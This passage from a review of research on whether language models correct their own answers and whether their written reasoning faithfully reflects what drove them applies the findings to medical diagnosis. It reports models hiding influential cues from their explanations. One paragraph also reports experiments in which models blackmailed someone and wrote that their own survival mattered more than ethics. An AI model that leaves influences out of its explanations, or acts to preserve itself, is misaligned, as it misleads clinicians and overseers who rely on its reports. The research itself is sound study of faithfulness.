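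Another option is to revise only some of the answers. Zhang trained a classifier to decide which ones, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On the reading questions, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning test, however, revising everything raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory.

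### Can models find their own mistakes?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They argued that models can't properly judge their own reasoning, and that earlier studies had hidden this. Those studies, including *Reflexion*, used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, so a right answer was never changed to a wrong one and accuracy couldn't fall.

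Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | First answer | With answer key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
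| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The gains with the answer key don't require much insight, since a model that just tried another option each time would also improve on multiple-choice questions. Without the key, accuracy fell in all four cases, though GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions.

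GPT-3.5 did especially badly on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer can bias it towards another option. The prompt's wording also mattered, as GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each test after two rounds of "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation."

Another objection is that reviewing takes several calls to the model, which could be used in other ways. When GPT-3.5 was asked each mathematics question nine times and its most common answer was used, its accuracy was 88.2%. When several copies of the model criticised each other's answers, also for a total of nine responses per question, accuracy was 83.0%.

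The other objection is that a review prompt may contain instructions that were missing from the first prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this on a writing task from *Self-Refine* that required certain content. With the original prompts, review raised the model's score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without review, and review then lowered the score to 75.1%.

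Later results are more mixed. Zhang tested 29 open models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark pairs. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on reading questions but only 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that revision works best when a model can check its answer. One of their tests was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false to make a formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. They also used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The fix and break rates in the table are calculated from their results, and all figures are percentages.

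| Test | Model | Before | Fix rate | Break rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34.5 |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 13.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 35.4 |

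In the SAT results, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. This is strong evidence that models can sometimes correct their reasoning without outside help.

Its accuracy also rose slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, but the pattern of revisions was very different. After revision, its answers were correct on only 23% of the questions it had first got right and on 12% of those it had first got wrong, so its first answer had little influence on whether its second was right. A model whose first answers are mostly wrong can gain accuracy by guessing again, without recognising any particular mistake.

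Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easily answers to each type of BBEH problem can be checked. Revision helped more on the types rated easier to check. Some medical tasks are easy to check, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight or comparing a prescription with a list of allergies, but it is not easy to check whether a faint line on an X-ray is the edge of a collapsed lung.

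Some apparent corrections occur because the scoring program could not read the first answer, not because the model's reasoning changed. If a model reaches its length limit before it states a final answer, the program marks the question wrong. If the review then ends with a clear, correct answer, the program records a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated such cases from real changes of answer. In the 12 combinations of model and test where the scorer could not read at least 5% of first answers, these formatting effects were larger than the effects of changed answers. In five tests of two much larger models, accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points after review, but none of the net gain came from changed answers.

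Models have some ability to notice errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of open models on mathematical problems. The models often recovered as they continued writing, either pointing out the error or working around it. But a model may notice an inserted error more easily than one of its own, because the inserted error isn't something it would have written.

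Reasoning-trained models rarely change their answer when they review their own work. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that follow such a model's first candidate answer. More than 90% kept the same answer, whether right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. A long passage of checking is therefore weak evidence that the model corrected an error.

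Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected 16.7%. But DeepSeek got only about 30 of the 500 problems wrong, so its rate is based on about five corrections. Li also found that the models corrected errors less well when they were told where the errors were. This contradicts earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that models can correct an error once they are given its location.

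### Review on medical questions

In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested the loop on three sets of text-only medical questions: MedQA; HeadQA, which draws on Spanish medical exams; and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings in research abstracts. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024.

The first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The review prompt assigned the model the role of "a critical medical reasoning reviewer" and included the question and the model's previous reasoning and answer. The model could either accept its previous response, which ended the loop, or write new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

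| Test | Questions | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.80 | 88.80 | 74.80 | 76.00 |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.39 | 90.57 | 79.10 | 79.10 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.80 | 69.00 | 71.60 | 69.60 |

These are small changes. GPT-4o got about 13 more answers right on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA. Further rounds didn't reliably help, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA rose and fell from round to round.

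Zhan and colleagues don't report fix and break rates, which can't be calculated from the overall change in accuracy alone. GPT-4o's gain on MedQA could mean that it corrected 8% of its errors and kept all its right answers, or that it corrected 15% of its errors and changed 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The difference would matter to a hospital, because in the second case some patients would lose a correct diagnosis.

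GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its answers at the first review on every test. On PubMedQA, it got 146 answers wrong but sent fewer than 75 answers, right or wrong, back for revision, so at least 71 wrong answers, nearly half, passed the first review. The model's approval of its own answer would have given a clinician little reason for extra confidence.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model asked to review its answer may stick with its first interpretation and use the review to justify it. They also think errors on PubMedQA often come from misreading the evidence, which a model is unlikely to correct by rereading its own reasoning. If so, this kind of review is also unlikely to correct a misread X-ray.

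One study did compare the prompts on images from real patients. Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs of 300 mouth lesions, each with a short case history. A biopsy had established the correct diagnosis. They used three prompts:

- The direct prompt asked for the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each.
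- The step-by-step prompt asked for the same list, but told the model to reason silently first.
- The self-reflection prompt asked for one provisional diagnosis, a short critique of it, and then either a confirmation or a revised list of three.

The model's first choice was correct in 49% of cases with the direct prompt, 55% with the step-by-step prompt and 49% with self-reflection. The combined estimates of two specialists were correct in 61%. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three choices in 70%, 82% and 73% of cases, respectively, and among the specialists' top three in 76%. On the easiest lesions, the specialists were right 89% of the time, compared with 57% for the model with self-reflection.

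Hassanein and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between the four prompts, but their tests don't fit a sample of 300. For the direct and step-by-step prompts, they counted only six cases in which one was right and the other wrong, four in one direction and two in the other. That net difference of two cases would equal six percentage points in a sample of about 33, but a six-point difference in a sample of 300 would take 18 cases. The accuracy figures may still be correct, but the significance tests don't justify concluding that the prompts perform equally well.

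The equal scores of 49% also don't show how often the model changed its provisional diagnosis after the critique, or whether the changes were improvements, because each prompt ran in a separate session. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning-trained model, so it may have checked its work internally with all three prompts.

Training a model to reflect may work better than prompting it to do so. *MedReflect* (2025) trained medical models on examples of reflection and correction that a smaller language model helped write. These models did better on several sets of medical questions, but took longer to answer because they wrote a reflection before each final decision.

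### A second look at the image

Checking a diagnosis from an X-ray should involve looking at the X-ray again. *Look Light, Think Heavy* tested whether vision-language models look at an image again when they check their answers. It covered 14 ordinary models and eight reasoning-trained ones, all from 2024 and 2025, on 12 types of task, none specifically medical.

The study first compared step-by-step prompting with direct answering. The table shows the average change in performance, in percentage points, for the six tasks with the clearest pattern.

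| Task | Change with step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, written reasoning tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. The other four tasks tested general perception, reading text in images, spatial reasoning, and whether models gave answers that the image doesn't support. Training to reason produced only modest gains in five open models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved much more, gaining 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles.

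The researchers sorted the models' mistakes by hand. On logic puzzles, more than 80% were errors in reasoning about visual details that the model had perceived correctly. The researchers also broke problems into smaller questions, some of which needed the image and some only text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the questions that needed the image.

One study divided each reasoning text into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label two kinds of reflection in each part. Visual reflection reconsiders what the image shows, as in "Let me double-check the image". Verbal reflection reconsiders the argument, as in "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong". Verbal reflection increased until about the middle of the text and then declined, while visual reflection declined throughout. In the models whose attention the study measured, attention to the image also fell as the text grew, much as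 Srivastava and colleagues found with X-ray reports.

The labels may exaggerate this contrast. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count even plain descriptions as visual reflection, such as a remark that there seems to be a red circle next to a box. Models tend to describe an image before they reason about it, so part of the decline may reflect that order. But even under this broad definition, the later parts of the text contained little visual reflection.

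The researchers then covered essential parts of the images with mosaics, which removed information the models needed. Both kinds of reflection became more frequent, which suggests that the models detected the problem, but they showed only a limited ability to decline to answer. The study's standard prompts require a final answer in a marked box, which may have discouraged them from declining. A clinical prompt that requires a diagnosis could have the same effect when an X-ray cuts off the top of a lung. The model might write that the area is hard to see and still give a diagnosis.

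OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images as it reasons, did better in one example. It noticed that part of the image was unclear, zoomed in, found that the detail was missing and declined to answer. Zooming in gave it a new view of the image, which a model that only rereads its own text doesn't get. Access to tools may not be enough, however. When prompted to use tools, GPT-4.1 tended to choose text-based ones such as calculators over ones that would have helped it examine the image.

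## Do explanations mention the cues that changed the answer?

Nobody knows in advance what drove a model's answer, so researchers can test its explanation by adding a cue to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the cue helped cause it, and an explanation that doesn't mention the cue leaves out part of the cause.

### How the cue test works

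Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has moved from another option to the cued one.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgment rate is the share of the kept cases in which it does.

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and the cue is a sentence saying that the referring doctor favours a particular wrong option. On 10 questions the model chose that option even without the cue, so those questions can't show an effect. On the other 90, the answer moves to the cued option 30 times, moves to another option 5 times and stays the same 55 times. Of the 30 explanations for answers that moved to the cued option, 12 mention the referring doctor, so the acknowledgment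 rate is 40%. The other 18 explanations don't mention the cue.

The acknowledgment rate can mislead without the number of unexplained changes. A second model might switch to the cued option on only 5 questions and never mention the cue. Its acknowledgment rate would be 0%, but it would have 5 unexplained changes, fewer than the first model's 18.

Chance also affects the result, since models sometimes change their answer when they get the same question twice. If 3 of the 30 answers would have changed without the cue, and their explanations don't mention it, those explanations left nothing out. The rate should then be 12/27, or 44%. Young reduced this problem by having the models choose the most probable token at each step.

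A high acknowledgment rate doesn't prove that explanations are faithful. The test covers one planted influence, and an explanation that mentions it may omit others.

### Results up to 2025

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, in one version Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the order. When the option in that position was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

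In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Of the two reasoning-trained models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that in the same study, reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the cue, and that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit cues for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

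These rates are low, but Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning-trained models mentioned cues significantly more often than models without such training.

### Rates for newer models

Young tested 12 open reasoning-trained models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cues. The table leaves out a sixth cue, reordering the options, which rarely changed an answer.

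| What the cue tells the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag labelled "answer key" contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

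Explanations mentioned the cue 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly better. The rates were lowest when the cue was an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. Both are common in medicine, where a patient's notes often contain a previous diagnosis.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the 2025 test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

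The choice of judge alone can change the rate considerably. Young also scored the same explanations with a keyword search and had a panel of three language models judge those without a match. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor cue from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that such a rate is not an objective property of a model. Rates from different studies can't be used to rank models unless the studies used the same cues and judge.

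The result depends even more on which part of the output the judge checks. In another keyword search, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the cue. In either case, a clinician who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

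The newest open models still omit influences from their explanations, especially indirect ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on issues such as a local vote on resettling refugees. The cue was information about the user's views, given either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which a model uses to look something up in another system.

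They applied a stricter standard than Young, counting only reasoning that stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user's views. All 15 models met this standard more often when the cue was a plain summary, and more often when the cue was in the user's message than in a tool result. The gap between the user's message and the tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Each of the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, so poor reading doesn't seem to be the reason.

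A model that looks up a patient's records would receive an earlier doctor's opinion in much the same way, through a tool and in the middle of a long note. This is a reason to run the test on medical records, but Gema and colleagues tested social and ethical preferences, so their results may not hold for diagnoses.

### Cues in images

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) extended the test to vision-language models. Its main test had 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

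Each question had two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy with helpful cues minus its accuracy with misleading ones, so a model that scored 90% and 65% would have a gap of 25 points. A cue with no effect would give a gap near zero. Balasubramanian and colleagues analysed explanations only where the gap was statistically significant, and calculated acknowledgment only for pairs the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one.

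GPT-4.1 then gave each explanation one of three labels:

- "Relied" means that the model gave its answer at least partly because of the cue.
- "Discarded" means that the explanation mentions the cue but treats it as making no difference.
- "Unmentioned" means that the cue doesn't appear.

Balasubramanian and colleagues count only the first as faithful. This is too strict for some explanations. When a question has two options, the answer a model would give without a cue must match its answer in one of the two versions. In that version the cue didn't change the answer, so an explanation that discards the cue may be correct. This may help explain why models acknowledged misleading cues more often than helpful ones.

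Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had smaller accuracy gaps than the others and acknowledged the cues much more often. Ordinary models and models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples almost never acknowledged the cues, however large their accuracy gaps. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning.

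Even the models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the arrangement of the objects. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Results on two other image sets fit this idea. Models often acknowledged relying on the background when telling water birds from land birds. None acknowledged relying on gender when judging whether a celebrity's hair was blond, although blond hair is more common among the women in that set and many explanations mentioned gender. An explanation could likewise mention a chest drain when describing an X-ray without giving it as a reason for the diagnosis.

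Sometimes a model argued for one answer and then gave the other. In one example, it wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can spot such reversals without running a second test. They were more common when the cue was misleading, but less common with image cues, which the models were also least likely to mention.

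*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) includes results for recent commercial models. Each question came with a mark in the image and a sentence in the prompt, both pointing to the same wrong option. The table covers only questions the model had answered correctly without cues.

| Task | Model | Followed the cues | Of these, mentioned neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|
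| Colour of a polygon | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Recoloured photographs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 48 | – |
| Art style and visual similarity | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 | 19 |

The samples are small and the procedures vary, so the results don't support a ranking. But they show that the same model can behave very differently across tasks. GPT-6 Luna ignored the cues on photographs, followed them on art style without mentioning them, and mentioned them in half of its errors on polygons.

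An explanation can also mention one cue and omit another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older open model, followed the combined cues on 49 of 50 polygon questions. It mentioned at least one cue in 43 of those 49 explanations, but mentioned the mark in the image in only eight. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't check whether the model could identify the mark, so it may have been influenced by something it couldn't describe. On an X-ray, the equivalent might be an arrow that an earlier reader drew. If the model cited the referral letter but not the arrow, a clinician could easily assume that it had listed everything that influenced it.

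### Three tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed commercial models on 100 text-only MedQA questions. The table summarises the results, in percent or percentage points.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Change after hiding one cited passage | −2 | −1 | −5 |
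| Chose B when examples favoured B but B was wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Followed a hint to a wrong answer | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Change in accuracy with that hint | −65 | −69 | −74 |
| Mentioned that hint | almost never | 51 | almost never |

The first test was a form of concept ablation. The models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

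Afolabi and colleagues take this as evidence that the cited reasons often didn't drive the answer, but medical questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One of their questions describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large microbe-filled spaces inside white blood cells, all of which point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model could use all the findings and still reach the diagnosis if the silver hair were removed. The researchers accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the cited findings.

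They also state that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their accuracy figures contradict this. For ChatGPT-5, the percentage of wrong answers that removals corrected was 28 points higher than the percentage of right answers that they spoiled. But the model had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. Its two-point drop in accuracy implies that removals corrected about a third of the wrong answers (fewer than three) and spoiled about 5% of the right ones (nearly five).

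The second test reused the idea of Turpin and colleagues, with three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. This had little effect on the models' answers, so it is not a flaw that none of the explanations mentioned the position of the correct answer.

In the third test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." A correct hint raised accuracy to 99% or 100%. A wrong hint switched 72% to 82% of answers to the hinted option, and only Claude's explanations mentioned it with any regularity. Claude still followed the wrong hint more often than ChatGPT-5 did. Following a hint isn't necessarily poor reasoning, since it may be reasonable to trust a user who says which option is correct. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse, because the reader then sees a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

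The researchers searched for mentions with keywords and checked a sample by hand, so they may have missed some subtle ones. They also saw only the models' returned explanations, and any hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hint more often. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested models on 1,153 medical questions and found far more mentions in the reasoning text than in the visible response. It also found that models were less likely to mention a bare claim that an option is correct than a false clinical statement supporting that option. A model that argues from a false clinical statement will usually repeat it, which at least gives a clinician the chance to notice the error.

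### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones, since every explanation leaves something out. They ran the test on three small models and got the usual result, in which at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers did not mention the cue. They then looked for signs that these explanations still reflected the models' reasoning.

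As their first piece of evidence, Zaman and Srivastava generated many explanations for each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. Generating more explanations made little difference when the cue was a data tag or black squares marking the answer. They conclude that many omissions of the professor's opinion reflect incompleteness.

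This is weak evidence, because even rare mentions add up over many attempts. If each explanation has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figure is 1.6%. A steep rise for one cue and a flat line for another could therefore just mean that models mention the first more often. Clinicians also usually read only one explanation.

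Their second argument is stronger. A cue can affect the answer directly, or it can change what the model writes, which then affects the answer. To separate the two, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let p be the probability of the cued answer:

direct effect = p(cue, original reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

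The new reasoning is what the model wrote when it saw the cue. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the cue nor the new reasoning, 0.40 with only the cue, and 0.45 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so much of the cue's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the cue.

With the professor cue, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger with the data tag, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Two larger models also showed indirect effects in several settings.

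These results should be read with caution because the language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that people found, so some explanations counted as omitting the cue did mention it. Written reasoning also often includes the answer, so it may give the model a conclusion rather than an argument. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues replaced a model's misled reasoning, a suggested answer alone corrected more of its errors than full reasoning did.

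The objection still holds in principle. Suppose a referral letter mentions a suspected pneumothorax, which leads a model to report a pleural line it would not otherwise have reported. If the model then diagnoses a pneumothorax because of the line, its explanation describes a real step towards the answer but omits the letter that prompted that step. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, the answer depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning is incomplete. The explanation would still mislead a clinician into counting the letter and the line as separate pieces of evidence, when the letter led the model to report the line.

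When the acknowledgment rate is 25%, the other 75% of explanations may therefore be incomplete rather than false. Either way, an explanation's silence about a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect. The objection also doesn't change the finding that acknowledgment rates are lower for image cues and for final answers, because that finding only compares what models report. Incompleteness doesn't account for an explanation that dismisses a cue that changed the answer, or one that argues for one option and then chooses another. But the cue test alone can't show that a model made up its reasons after settling on an answer, because that depends on whether changing the reasoning would have changed the answer.

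## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it. These reasoning edits leave the question and image unchanged, whereas cue tests add something to the question and other tests remove clinical facts from it.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

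Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried several edits on a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one of their problems, 30% of an invented people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of the people own at least four? The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The edits were as follows:

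- Truncation cuts the reasoning off after a certain sentence and asks for the answer. If the model still chooses 7.2% after the first sentence, it didn't need the rest.
- Inserting a mistake changes one step and lets the model continue from there. When the 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer changed because of the error.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on the exact wording and not just the content.
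- Filler replaces the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy stays high, the model benefits from the extra computation and not from what it writes.

How much the model's answers depended on its written reasoning varied greatly between tests. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. It also raised accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. Reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate. On a logic test, it influenced answers more than on any other test except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Paraphrasing the reasoning had little effect on accuracy, and filler text didn't improve it.

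Lanham and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if its answer was fixed before the reasoning was written. Similarly, a radiologist might recognise a collapsed lung at a glance and then correctly report that the pleural line revealed it. That explanation would be true even though deleting it from the report wouldn't change the diagnosis.

They also noticed that the model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning, so they paraphrased only the beginning. A paraphrase of the whole text would have revealed the answer. Any edited reasoning can reveal the answer in this way, and the problem is worst when the reasoning is only a sentence long.

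### Easy questions, hard questions and unnatural edits

Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that smaller, newer models also depend more on their reasoning when questions are hard. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were then wrong.

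| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's original accuracy on the three tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on the tests it found harder. The type of error doesn't explain this, because Gemma followed 64.5% of the errors when Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, as they had in the school mathematics. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the scoring program misread some correct answers. In a random sample, two human annotators put Gemma's rate at 24%, compared with the program's 44%, but even 24% was the highest rate of the three tests.

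DeepSeek's reasoning-trained model rarely followed errors edited into its written steps, although its original accuracy was low. Those steps came after its long thinking text, so it may already have reached an answer before writing them.

Models sometimes correct mistakes in their written reasoning without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm but then uses the correct 13 cm to find the perimeter. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

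A model may also ignore an edit because the edit doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to add a thought, such as a doubt, to a model's reasoning. In the first, they inserted a sentence that was handwritten or taken from other reasoning. In the second, they had the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation that expressed the thought. In scenarios where models could blackmail someone, inserted sentences barely changed how often the models did so. Sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. An ignored edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning.

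Reasoning taken from elsewhere can still affect a model's answer, however. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt for one decision with 90% of the reasoning from another. When the two decisions conflicted, the model's preferred action matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of pairs.

Macar and colleagues also found that some stated reasons had almost no effect on what models did. Before blackmailing someone, some models wrote that their own survival mattered more than ethics. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning until such statements no longer appeared, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

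In another experiment, the researchers took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about a professor's opinion, but that never mentioned the hint. They removed the hint from the question and gave the reasoning back to the model sentence by sentence. The model became gradually more likely to choose the hinted answer. This agrees with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a cue can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

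### Text in the context and knowledge in the weights

A model can still use a fact it learned in training after a researcher deletes that fact from the written reasoning, because the fact is stored in the model's parameters, also called its weights. An example is the fact that air around the lung leaves a dark area without lung markings.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Contextual faithfulness means that the answer depends on the reasoning text in the model's context. Parametric faithfulness means that the reasoning matches the knowledge in the weights that the model uses to answer.

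To test parametric faithfulness, researchers had a model write out its reasoning, then used a method called unlearning, which trains the model to make one step less likely while trying to leave everything else intact. They then asked the model the same question again and had it answer without writing any reasoning. They counted the original reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one step changed the answer.

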